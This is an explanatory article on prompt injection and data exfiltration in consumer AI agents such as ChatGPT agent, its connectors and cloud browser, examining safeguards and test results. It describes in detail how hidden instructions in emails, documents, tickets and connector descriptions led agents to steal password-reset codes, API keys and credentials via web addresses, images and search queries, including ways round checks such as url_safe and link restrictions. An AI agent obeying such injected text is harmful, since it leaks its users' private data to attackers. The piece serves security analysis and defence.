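# The Lethal Trifecta in Consumer AI Agents: Private Data, Untrusted Content and Exfiltration in ChatGPT Agent, Connectors and Atlas

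## What the lethal trifecta is

The lethal trifecta is a set of three abilities that become dangerous when a single AI agent has all of them: reading private data, taking in text that an attacker may have written, and sending information out. An AI agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) with tools that let it do things such as search a mailbox or open a web page. Simon Willison, a software developer and the founder of the open-source project Datasette, set out the idea on 16 June 2025 in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three abilities into stealing its user's data, and that users who combine tools can stay safe only by never giving one agent all three.

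The claim is relevant to ChatGPT because OpenAI has kept adding those abilities. Connectors link ChatGPT to a user's other accounts, such as Gmail or Google Drive. Agent mode lets the model browse and act on websites for the user. Before most of these features existed, Willison had seen the attack work on ChatGPT (April 2023), on its plugins (May 2023) and on Operator, an early OpenAI browsing agent (February 2025).

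### The three conditions

Willison lists them in this order:

- access to private data, which is one of the commonest reasons for giving an agent tools in the first place;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to a thief. Security people call the theft exfiltration; the means of sending is the outbound channel.

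Untrusted content includes web pages, but also shared documents, support tickets and incoming email, since strangers can write all of those. A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's collection, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a case from May 2025 involving GitHub, the site where programmers store code. GitHub's official tool for connecting AI models could read problem reports that anyone can file, read the user's private projects, and publish proposed changes where outsiders would see them. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that one hostile report could lead an agent to publish the names of the private projects.

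Willison's June post names seventeen products that researchers had broken in this way. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the outbound channel. Hostile instructions could still influence the model, but they could no longer make it send private data to an attacker. This fix works when the vendor controls all of a product's tools, but no vendor can patch a combination of tools that users choose themselves.

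Most publicly known cases are demonstrations like these, and few thefts are known. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still ranked prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications in August 2026, as Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

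Attackers exploit the trifecta through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The user is the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user is the one trying to make a model break its maker's rules. Willison complains in the newsletter edition of the June post (2025) that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the problem, because they see little harm in a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor.

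The weakness comes from how a language model receives its input. Software splits all text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as one sequence. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the web page that a tool has just fetched. The model predicts what should come next, but nothing in the sequence reliably separates the user's words from the page author's.

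Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, the software pastes it unchecked into a query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is falsely reassuring because a language model has no such separation and internally "there is only ever 'next token'". If a recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV that asks for approval, and the model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as the same kind of input.

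Developers can mark which parts of a prompt are data, train models to prioritize the right instructions, or scan incoming text for attacks. David C argues that these measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but that they impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. On this view, prompt injection is better compared to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider without privileges tricks a privileged program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C argues that a language model is inherently confusable, so designers should limit what it can do when someone confuses it.

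Opinions differ on how permanent this is. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) argues that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, though models are quickly getting better at blocking specific cases. A reader commented on the post that the problem is specific to models that take in a single undifferentiated stream, and that other architectures seem possible. The reader may be right, but that doesn't help someone who links a mailbox to an assistant built on the present kind of model.

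### A hostile email, followed through

Meta's design guide *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of Email-Bot, an assistant with full access to a mailbox.

A user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's unread mail. The assistant's software fetches the new messages and adds their text to the prompt. One message comes from an attacker, who in Willison's version addresses the assistant directly, pretends to pass on the user's wishes, and asks it to forward the user's password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. The prompt now contains two sets of instructions, and the model sometimes follows both. When it does, it calls the search tool, and the mail server returns the reset emails because the assistant has the user's own access. Their text is added to the prompt. The model then uses the send tool to email them to the attacker's address, deletes the originals,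 and writes the summary the user asked for.

The assistant had permission for all of those steps, so the mail server did not block them. The attacker needed only an email address, not a password or access to the user's computer.

If the designer removes the untrusted content, the assistant in Meta's version processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, and the attacker's message never reaches the model. The attacker can still try to take over a friend's account or plant text in something a friend is likely to forward. The user loses help with mail from strangers, which for many people is most of the mail they want help with. Willison thinks untrusted content is the hard condition to remove in practice, because there are so many ways for hostile text to get in.

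Another option is to remove the private data, perhaps by running the assistant in a separate test account, so that it reads whatever arrives but has no access to old mail. An attacker who takes control of it will find nothing worth stealing beyond the messages in front of it, but can still make it send things. The assistant also becomes much less useful, because it cannot look up last month's invoice or recall what a colleague agreed to.

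The last option is to close the outbound channel. The assistant can read everything but can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft. Hostile instructions may still take hold, and the attacker can use them to distort the summary, hide a message from it, or have the assistant prepare a misleading draft in the hope that the user approves it without reading. Meta warns about this kind of careless approval. Unless it happens, the private text stays in the mailbox, and the user loses only unattended replies. This is why Willison calls the outbound channel generally the easiest condition to remove. It is also the one designers most often wrongly believe they have removed.

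### Opening a web address sends data

An assistant that cannot send messages may still be able to browse, and browsing sends information as well as receiving it.

To open a page, software sends a request to the server named at the start of the address. The request includes the rest of the address, which the server's owner can read in an ordinary log. Legitimate sites rely on this, and many search engines receive search terms this way. An attacker exploits it by writing instructions that lead the model to add the stolen text to the end of an address on the attacker's server and then open that address. The page can be blank, because the request itself delivers the data.

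Willison describes how Abi Raghuram demonstrated this in September 2025 on Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents. A PDF contained instructions in white text on a white background. An agent that read the file followed the instructions, collected client names and revenue figures, joined them into one long string, and passed a web address containing that string to its web-search tool. Images can leak data in a similar way. If a chat window displays an image from an outside server, the user's device requests it automatically when the user views the answer, and the image's address can carry the data.

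*Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on AI coding assistants, treats any tool that fetches web content without user approval as a leak in itself. One assistant it examined had such a tool, and an attacker could use it to extract anything in the assistant's working text, including the contents of open files. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured the effect in a test system that automatically previewed web addresses. The injected text triggered an outgoing request about 89% of the time, while the assistant's answer still looked normal. Checks that examined only the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The researchers also split the secret across several requests so no single request would look suspicious. This made the attack less reliable, cutting their main leakage measure by 73%, but did not stop it.

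An agent with an unrestricted browser meets two of the trifecta's three conditions, because the web exposes it to untrusted content and gives it a channel for sending data out. It meets the third if it also has access to private data. OpenAI later built a check called Safe Url to deal with this channel, which tests whether an address could carry a user's data before ChatGPT opens it.

### Why stopping 95% of attacks is not enough

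Many companies sell filters, often called guardrails, that are meant to detect and block prompt injections. Willison notes that these companies tend to advertise a catch rate of about 95%, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". In later posts, he describes even 99% as a failing grade.

If each try independently has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a filter that blocks 95% of tries, *p* is 0.05, so the chance passes one half at 14 tries and reaches about 64% at 20. A 99% filter only raises the number of tries needed to reach 64% to about 102, and an email costs almost nothing to send.

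The calculation wrongly assumes that the tries are independent, meaning each has the same 5% chance whatever happened to the others. The result can therefore be too high or too low.

An attacker who sends the same blocked email twenty times does worse than the formula predicts, because the repeats are closer to one try than to twenty. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) makes a related point about security testing, where a large set of recorded attacks may be one attack repeated. Published results show the pattern. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which The Decoder covered in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model 4.7% of the time, almost exactly the 5% that the example's 95% filter lets through. A July 2026 Anthropic system card (a safety report published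 with a model) gives similar figures for newer models on a different benchmark. The last column below applies the formula to the measured single-try rate.

| Model | Success in one try | Number of tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
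| GPT 5.6 Sol, from OpenAI (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Every measured figure is below the prediction, and the gap is very large at 100 tries, because attacks succeed more easily in some situations than in others. The same system card describes a test in which Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Opus 5 in 14 tasks where the model operated a computer, with 200 tries at each task. With extended reasoning switched on, 0.54% of all tries succeeded. Spread evenly, that rate would have broken about nine of the 14 tasks, but every success was in a single task. An average attack success rate therefore gives users very little idea of whether their own setup is vulnerable.

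Other attackers do much better than the formula predicts, because they learn. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. It used methods that try an attack, score the result, revise and try again, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences make the user's request stand out, one by marking trusted text with special symbols and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of old attacks beat these as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human contestants in an online competition with over 500 entrants also beat both. So a filter that stops 95% of the attacks in its test set may stop far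 fewer when attackers adapt.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. Anthropic argues that real attackers are usually worse off than its test attackers, since they do not know the exact system they face and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. That is true enough for an attack on one chosen person. But Anthropic also notes in the same document that one hostile text on a public page can reach any agent that reads it, so an attacker could get twenty tries from twenty strangers who each ask an assistant about the same page.

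The best evidence for optimism is a public challenge that Willison (2026) described in June 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, protected by little more than a short list of written prohibitions. About 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails, and nobody got the secret. A defence that let 5% through would have failed around 300 times. Willison took this as a sign that the training done by AI companies is working, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Both conclusions seem right. The 64% figure shows how quickly a small failure rate adds up against a persistent attacker, but it should not be taken as a forecast for any real product. Nobody can measure in advance how often a defence will fail against attacks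 that nobody has written yet. A deterministic control, meaning a limit that ordinary software enforces regardless of how an attack is worded, does not depend on that measurement.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each condition as present or absent, but real products often remove a condition only partly. For example, to stop the theft by web address described above, Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared in pages it had already opened, so Claude could not make up its own. In 2026 Ayush Paul got round this with a site that had a link for each letter of the alphabet and gave Claude a pretext to spell out the user's name by following the links in order. According to Willison, Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found inside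 the pages it fetches.

Lists of approved sites have failed in a similar way. Salesforce, which makes sales software, limited the sites from which its AI agent's answers could load images, but one approved domain had expired, and researchers registered it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to a short list that included Anthropic's own servers, so the security firm PromptArmor had the agent upload files there under an attacker's account. A designer filling in a checklist would have marked the outbound channel as closed in all three products. Because the rule's conditions are yes-or-no, it doesn't measure how much narrowing a channel reduces the risk. The size of that reduction matters a good deal for Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that cuts off most outbound channels, and for designs such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came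 from and limits where it may go.

The other gap is that the rule covers only data theft. An attacker who controls an agent may prefer to delete files, send phishing messages to the user's friends or make a purchase, none of which requires private data to leave. Willison acknowledged this in his newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and welcomed Meta's design guide as an answer to it. Meta published the guide on 31 October 2025 and credits both the lethal trifecta and a rule that the Chromium browser project added to its security documentation in 2019. The Chromium rule allows code to combine no more than two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

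Meta's version lists three properties an agent can have: it processes untrustworthy inputs [A], has access to sensitive systems or private data [B], and can change state or communicate externally [C]. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these within one session. An agent that needs all three should not operate on its own, and at a minimum a person or another reliable check must approve what it does.

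"Change state" is the important addition, covering anything the agent can alter, whether or not information gets out. Suppose an assistant reads mail from strangers, has access to the whole archive, and can delete messages but not send them or browse. By Willison's definition it is safe because it has no outbound channel. Under Meta's rule it has all three properties, so a person should approve the deletions. Meta also counts properties by session, so an agent may change which ones it has partway through. For example, it can browse the open web without private data, then gain access to internal systems once its ability to communicate is permanently switched off.

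Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties as safe, including untrusted input together with the power to change things. Willison soon objected, in a note added to *New prompt injection papers*, that this pair can do harm even where there are no secrets to steal, and that making an exception for it would spoil the simplicity of the rule. The objection is sound, because an agent that reads public web pages and can post in its user's name is a danger to that user even without access to private files. Meta does present the rule as a supplement to older principles, such as giving a program no more access than its task requires. It also acknowledges that the rule fits some of the most sought-after uses badly, above all agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or does little good.

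## ChatGPT agent at its launch in July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, a month after Willison published his rule. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes it as a merger of two earlier products. Operator could scroll, click and type on websites but could not do deep analysis or write detailed reports. Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes them up, could not click through a site or reach pages behind a login. OpenAI had seen many people give Operator jobs that suited Deep Research better, so it gave one model both sets of abilities and some new tools. Users on the paid Pro, Plus and Team plans could choose agent mode in any conversation. Enterprise and Edu customers got it on 8 August, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

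### What the product joined together

The agent worked on its own remote virtual computer, which had a visual browser, a text browser for quicker reading, and a command-line terminal for running code. It used the visual browser as Operator had, by looking at screenshots and then clicking and typing. It could also search the user's other accounts through connectors.

These tools shared one workspace, so the model could open a page in the text browser, download a file from it, process the file in the terminal and look at the result in the visual browser. This made the agent much more useful than the separate tools, but it also meant the agent could send out through one tool what it had brought in through another.

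| Part of the agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual browser | Yes, on any site the user had logged it into | Yes, any page it looked at | Yes, through page requests, forms and webmail |
| Text browser | Not by itself | Yes, any page it read | Yes, through the addresses it opened |
| Connectors | Yes, such as mail, calendars and files | Yes, since strangers can send mail and share files | No, because they could only read |
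| Terminal | Only files already in the workspace | Yes, in files from the web | Narrow, because OpenAI restricted its requests |

Once the user had logged in to a site, the visual browser could meet all three conditions without connectors. Connectors made the trifecta easier to assemble, because a user who had linked Gmail exposed the mailbox without logging in to anything during the task. Connectors were read-only at launch, so a user who wanted the agent to reply to an email had to log in to the mail site through the browser.

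OpenAI handled logins with a "takeover mode", in which the user took control of the remote browser and typed the password. The model did not see what the user typed, so no injected instruction could make it repeat the password. But the browser was still logged in to the site when the agent took back control. Cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, also lasted between sessions until the user cleared them or the site ended the login. If a user logged in to an account for one task, the agent could therefore still access its private data during an unrelated task days later.

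The product's help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, gives an example of how this could go wrong. A user makes an ordinary request for the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner, checking their calendar and recent emails first. While researching restaurants, the agent reads a malicious comment on a web page with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website. The mailbox supplies the private data, the comment is the untrusted content, and the browser is the outbound channel.

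OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, that prompt injection could do more harm than in its earlier launches because the agent had more tools available at once. This is close to Willison's argument. OpenAI also acknowledged in its launch post that the overall risk was higher even with the new safeguards.

### The launch safeguards

OpenAI listed six safeguards against prompt injection in the system card and noted that the list was incomplete.

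The first was robustness training, which taught the model to resist instructions in web pages and elsewhere. It targeted the untrusted content condition, but it only made the model less likely to obey hostile text and did not keep that text away from the model. This protection depends entirely on the model's judgement, so David C's argument that a language model is inherently confusable fully applies to it.

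OpenAI also used automated monitors and filters, but said little about them except that there were several and that it could update them rapidly when it learned of a new attack. It did not say whether they inspected incoming pages, the model's behaviour or outgoing requests, so it is hard to assign them to one condition. Some may have been simple pattern-matching software, but they still had to recognize an attack to stop it, so they do not count as deterministic controls. Their advantage was probably that a company can change a filter much faster than it can retrain a model.

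Confirmation requests limited the ways an attacker could get data out. OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before it finalized an action that would affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. An attacker who wanted the agent to email a stolen document would then have to get the request past the user. However, the model decided when to ask, and the attacker's text was part of what it was reading when it decided. Even if it did ask, the user might approve the request carelessly, as Meta warned. Most people also wouldn't expect to approve the opening of a web page, and OpenAI gave no sign that the agent asked before doing so. An attacker could therefore probably have had the agent send out private data in a web address without the user being asked.

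Watch Mode, which OpenAI carried over from Operator, required the user to supervise the visual browser in sensitive contexts, such as when the agent was logged in to an email or banking account. Once on, it stayed on for the rest of the task, and the agent paused if the user became inactive or moved away from the conversation. OpenAI's launch post gave sending emails as an example of a task that needed this supervision.

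Watch Mode's pause looks like a deterministic control, because ordinary software can detect that a user has left a page, and hostile text cannot change what it detects. OpenAI did not say whether a fixed list of sites or a model decided what counted as sensitive. Keeping Watch Mode on for the rest of the task was sensible, because private text stays in the model's input after the agent leaves the mailbox, and the next site it visits may be more dangerous than the mailbox was.

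OpenAI described Watch Mode as covering only the visual browser. If the agent read mail through the Gmail connector and then opened a hostile page in the text browser, Watch Mode would not have come on, even though all three conditions of the lethal trifecta were present. Users could also schedule a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, and a scheduled task that relied on connectors could run with no user present. Even when Watch Mode was on, it could establish only that the user was present. That user could still miss a page request that leaked data, because a single request takes a moment and looks much like the dozens of others the agent makes during a task.

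OpenAI restricted the terminal more tightly, allowing it to make only GET requests, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government data, along with associated information. A GET request retrieves data from a server, and uploading a file usually requires a different kind of request, so code in the terminal could not simply post a folder of the user's documents to an attacker. Software can enforce this rule regardless of what the model has read, which makes it the clearest deterministic control on an outbound channel in the launch design.

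The terminal's network restrictions still left some room for exfiltration, because a GET request can carry data in its address. The risk was small for datasets if they came from a short list of official servers. OpenAI did not say which servers the terminal could fetch images from. If it could use any server, an attacker could have received stolen text in an image's address.

Finally, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory, which keeps details about a user from earlier conversations, citing the risk of exfiltration. This was the only one of the six safeguards that entirely removed a source of private data. It was also fully deterministic, since no attack can extract information that the agent does not have. The agent could still reach linked accounts, logged-in sites, uploaded files and the conversation itself.

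OpenAI imposed two further limits for other reasons. It blocked the agent from certain websites linked to harmful or illicit activities that its policies prohibit. This blocklist is deterministic, but it cannot include a server that an attacker has not yet set up. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some tasks, such as transfers between financial accounts. Refusals can limit the damage after an attacker has taken control, but they leave all three conditions in place. In OpenAI's test, the agent refused high-stakes financial tasks 89% of the time, less often than Operator did when running on o3 (98%) or GPT-4o (92%).

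### What the tests measured

OpenAI published four results for resistance to prompt injection. Each figure in the table is the share of attacks the model resisted.

| Test | Content of the test | ChatGPT agent | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, text browser | Artificially generated web pages with stray instructions or attempts to extract data | 99.5% | not given | not given |
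| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | Scenarios that testers had found while attacking the system | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| In-context exfiltration, visual browser | Attempts to extract data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Active exfiltration, visual browser | Attempts to make the agent fetch sensitive data and then send it out | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The 99.5% figure is the most likely to mislead. That test used synthetic attacks and mixed attempts at theft with instructions that were merely irrelevant. The 95% figure comes from a different browser and from attacks that people devised, so the two numbers do not show that the text browser was safer. Both are also less informative about theft than the other two results.

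On those, the model failed in 22% of cases when the data was already in the conversation and in 33% when it had to retrieve the data, as it would with the reset code in OpenAI's restaurant example. A 95% filter is inadequate because attackers can try repeatedly, and an attacker with a one-in-three chance per try would succeed more often than not within two independent tries.

The active attacks worked better, which is odd because they require more steps from the agent and so give it more chances to notice that something is wrong. All three systems in the table show the same pattern. The active set may have contained stronger attacks, but OpenAI did not discuss the difference.

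ChatGPT agent also resisted data theft less well than the o3 version of Operator, by two points in one test and eight in the other, and it had more tools for an attacker to misuse. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, so the gap is hard to interpret. An eight-point gap could easily be chance with 100 cases per system, but almost certainly not with 1,000. Either way, the figures do not support the idea that the new model's training had made up for its wider access.

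All four results measure the model's behaviour alone, without the monitors, confirmations or Watch Mode, as OpenAI stated above the table in the card. A real attack had to get past those safeguards too, so the success rate against the finished product should have been lower than 22% or 33%. OpenAI published no figure for the complete set of safeguards, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The results may also understate the risk, because they come from fixed sets of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences which do well on fixed sets often fail against attackers who adapt.

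The card also reports no injection test in which the agent read the hostile text through a connector, such as in an email or shared file, although OpenAI named connectors as a source from which an attacker might steal data. Every published test placed the text in a web page or in something else the agent saw in its browser.

Several cybersecurity organizations attacked the product before launch, mainly with injection techniques that could steal data. OpenAI kept the details private to avoid helping future attackers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined ordinary software flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got through the protections about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day. Unlike the tests in the card, this attack was run against the product's working defences, but it relied on software flaws as well as the model's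 weakness, so its success rate is not comparable with the card's figures.

OpenAI separately measured the agent's "confirmation recall", the share of occasions requiring confirmation on which it asked for one. The agent scored 91.0%, about the same as Operator on GPT-4o (90.8%) and on o3 (92.1%). OpenAI believes this figure understates the agent's performance because the test wrongly counted many correct cases as failures. Recall was higher for critical actions, at 100% for changing permissions, such as those on cloud documents, 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. In eight further tasks, which OpenAI chose for their high risk of accidental disclosure and checked by hand, the agent never shared the sensitive data without asking.

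The result for permissions matters because an attacker can steal a document by getting the agent to give an outsider access to it, without sending the contents through a web address or email. An agent that always asks before changing permissions closes off this convenient route.

But these were tests of whether the agent made mistakes. OpenAI reported them under that heading, and its description does not mention an attacker. A model that reliably asks permission while trying to serve the user may be less reliable after reading a page that claims the user has already agreed. The card contains no measurement of that second case, the one that matters for the trifecta. Recall also leaves out how often the agent asked unnecessarily, and a user who has dismissed many pointless questions is more likely to approve a harmful one.

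### Which conditions the design narrowed

The launch design narrowed private data and the outbound channel in places, and it removed none of the three conditions.

The agent had no memory and could not see passwords, but it could read whatever the user connected or logged in to. It faced almost no limit on untrusted content, because the product was meant to read the open web and the blocklist excluded only sites that were objectionable for other reasons. Training reduced the influence of hostile text on the model but not the amount of hostile text it could encounter.

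Of the three parts of the trifecta, OpenAI did most to limit exfiltration. It restricted the terminal, required confirmation for emails and purchases, and made the connectors read-only. The browsers were the main remaining route. OpenAI described no check for private data in web addresses before the agent opened them, though its list of safeguards was incomplete and it may have had one that it did not disclose. In the published design, restricting the terminal protected much less than it appears to, because the model could read a file there and then send out its contents through a browser.

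A stricter design would have made the agent much less useful. One of the first requests suggested in the launch post was to look at the user's calendar and brief them on upcoming client meetings using recent news. To do this, the agent must read the calendar and then search the web for the clients. The search terms contain private data, which the agent sends out because the user wants it to. A rule that nothing from the calendar may leave the agent would have stopped both the attack and the briefing. To block the attack but allow the briefing, the software would need to track which data was going where and why, which is much harder than switching off a feature.

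The design is easier to defend as a supervised agent than as one that removed an element of the trifecta. Confirmations and Watch Mode were an early attempt at the kind of approval that Meta's guide called for three months later when an agent has all three of the properties it lists. They covered purchases, messages and sensitive sites in the visual browser reasonably well, but not a page request that followed a connector search, which is the simplest way to steal data with these tools.

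Users could reduce the risk themselves by limiting the agent's access to private data. OpenAI advised them to enable only the connectors that a task needed, to avoid sensitive logins or log out afterwards, and to avoid broad requests such as asking the agent to check their email and handle everything. If someone used no connectors or logins and typed in nothing confidential, the agent still read untrusted content and had an outbound channel, but it had little private data to leak. This was the safest way to use the product, but it gave up much of what set the agent apart from an ordinary web search, and it depended on people reading the advice. Enterprise customers had somewhat more protection because agent mode was off by default and their administrators chose which connectors it could use.

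### What has become of agent mode

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. Its help page now begins with a notice that the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, and its cloud browser. Outdated text further down the page still describes agent mode as available on paid plans, with Watch Mode and monthly message limits.

It is unclear when agent mode was withdrawn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date the launch of Work to 9 July 2026, but the entries from late June to the end of October that year do not announce the end of agent mode. Paying users complained that it had gone in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*. One of them found that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site asked for a login.

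OpenAI at first limited the new cloud browser to public websites that required no sign-in or payment, according to early instructions in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. This briefly made it safer than the old browser because it had no private accounts to expose, although connected apps could still supply private data. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI added support for signed-in websites for Plus and Pro users. Logins now persist for later tasks until they expire, as they did in agent mode.

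As in July 2025, the agent asks for confirmation before bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. The current documentation for the cloud browser describes no counterpart to Watch Mode. OpenAI instead invites users to leave the conversation or close their computer while a task runs. The browser pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. By default it also asks for permission before it visits a new website, a check on the outbound channel that OpenAI did not describe for agent mode in 2025.

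Connected apps can now change data as well as read it. For example, a plugin that OpenAI released in October 2026 lets ChatGPT update events in a user's iCloud calendar.

The terminal restriction also appears to be gone. Willison (2026) tested the new product at the end of August in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*. According to a summary by news.baeke.info (2026), he found that its code environment had internet access, apparently to any domain, and could communicate with outside services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* mentions separate controls for browser use and network access in company workspaces that support them.

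It is less clear whether the ban on memory still applies. OpenAI's current pages on Work and the cloud browser do not mention switching memory off. According to the release notes for 14 August 2026, Work is unavailable in projects whose memory is isolated from the user's other conversations. This suggests that Work draws on the user's general memory, but OpenAI does not say so directly.

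## Attacks through connected accounts

ChatGPT's connectors appeared before agent mode and have outlived it, and some of the most detailed published attacks on ChatGPT go through them.

Linking an account gives an agent access to private data and exposes it to untrusted content, which are two of the trifecta's three conditions. A Gmail account contains private data such as old invoices or a letter from the HR department, which is probably what the user has in mind when connecting it. Anyone who knows the address can also send a message to that mailbox, and the connector retrieves strangers' messages along with the private ones. *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, which attacked ChatGPT twice in 2025, extends this point to every service a user can link, including Outlook, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Any of them can supply both data to steal and instructions for stealing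 it.

Connected services differ in how easily a stranger can put text in them. A shared drive takes a little more work than a mailbox, since the attacker has to share a file or get someone to pass it on. A company's task tracker may hold only colleagues' text, unless it also takes in customers' complaints. Making a connector read-only doesn't solve this, because the model still reads both the private data and the hostile text.

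The account owner may never see the hostile text. Abi Raghuram used white-on-white text against Notion, and Radware also lists tiny type and placement at the end of a long thread or in a disclaimer that people skip.

So a designer who offers connectors can defend mainly by restricting how data leaves. OpenAI tightened those restrictions during 2025, and the published attacks largely used the routes that remained open.

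### A poisoned document and a linked Google Drive

*AgentFlayer*, which the security company Zenity published in August 2025, describes an attack in which the attacker adds instructions to a document in white type one pixel high and waits for someone to upload it to ChatGPT, perhaps for a summary. A malicious employee could do the same to every document they can access, or send colleagues long, respectable-looking files that they would be likely to upload to ChatGPT.

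When the victim asks for the summary, ChatGPT also reads the hidden text. The text imitates the markers that show where an uploaded file ends, so that what follows looks like the user's own request. The rest is a story about a developer with a deadline who urgently needs API keys, strings that let one program use another's private or paid services. ChatGPT searches the victim's linked Google Drive and finds the keys.

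To get the keys out, Zenity had ChatGPT put them in the address of an image in its answer, so that the victim's browser would send them when it displayed the image.

This failed at first. OpenAI already knew that images could leak data, and ChatGPT's interface ran each image address through a check called url_safe before displaying the image. The check rejected Zenity's server. Zenity then moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft service where any customer can store files, and the image appeared. Customers can log every request for their stored files, including anything added to the end of the address, so the keys were recorded in Zenity's log.

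The check seems to have judged whether the host was reputable, but the risk depended on who could read the host's logs. Anyone can rent space on a storage service, so an attacker may be able to read logs on a reputable host. Salesforce's list of approved image sites had much the same weakness.

An attacker could not take very much this way, because the stolen text has to fit inside a web address, and web software commonly rejects addresses longer than a few thousand characters. That is enough for API keys but not for a folder of contracts, though an attacker might try to spread a longer text over several images. The limit protects less than it appears to, because keys and passwords are short and often worth more than the documents around them.

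Zenity calls the attack zero-click because the victim does nothing unusual after uploading the file. Radware describes a very similar attack, in which the victim shares a hostile file with ChatGPT, as one-click. The distinction matters because Zenity's attacker needs a particular person to choose to upload a particular file, whereas an email arrives in the mailbox without any action by the victim.

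Zenity gave no date for reporting the problem to OpenAI and described no fix, but warned that OpenAI's existing protections were not enough. Radware later wrote that OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses, both for images and for browsing. That rule would have stopped Zenity's method, which relied on ChatGPT adding the keys to the image's address.

### Connectors that only search and fetch

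Security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to exfiltrate data without an image or a browser. He described it in 2025 in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, about two months after his tests.

OpenAI let users build their own connectors for Deep Research only if each connector offered exactly two functions, search and fetch. Rehberger discovered this when ChatGPT rejected his first attempt for violating the guidelines. He acknowledged the benefit of the restriction, which keeps Deep Research away from custom tools that change or delete data. But whoever runs a connector's server can read the search queries sent to it, just as a website's operator can read the web addresses requested from it.

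Rehberger built a connector called Remote Matrix to log everything ChatGPT sent it. He enabled it alongside Linear, which software teams use to track tasks, and asked Deep Research for a table of all open issues. Deep Research proposed a plan, asked whether to search both sources, and began the research.

Rehberger had hidden instructions in some of the Linear tickets. ChatGPT put sensitive details from the tickets into its queries to Remote Matrix. In one case it combined a live service's name and credentials, taken from several tickets, in a single query. He also tried putting instructions in Remote Matrix's description of itself, and ChatGPT began writing its queries in the voice of a caveman. That was a joke, but it means that a connector's description is untrusted content, even before the connector returns any results.

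A leftover ticket containing an old test aimed at Devin, another company's coding agent, caused ChatGPT to start looking for a way to post a message on Slack, which Rehberger had not planned.

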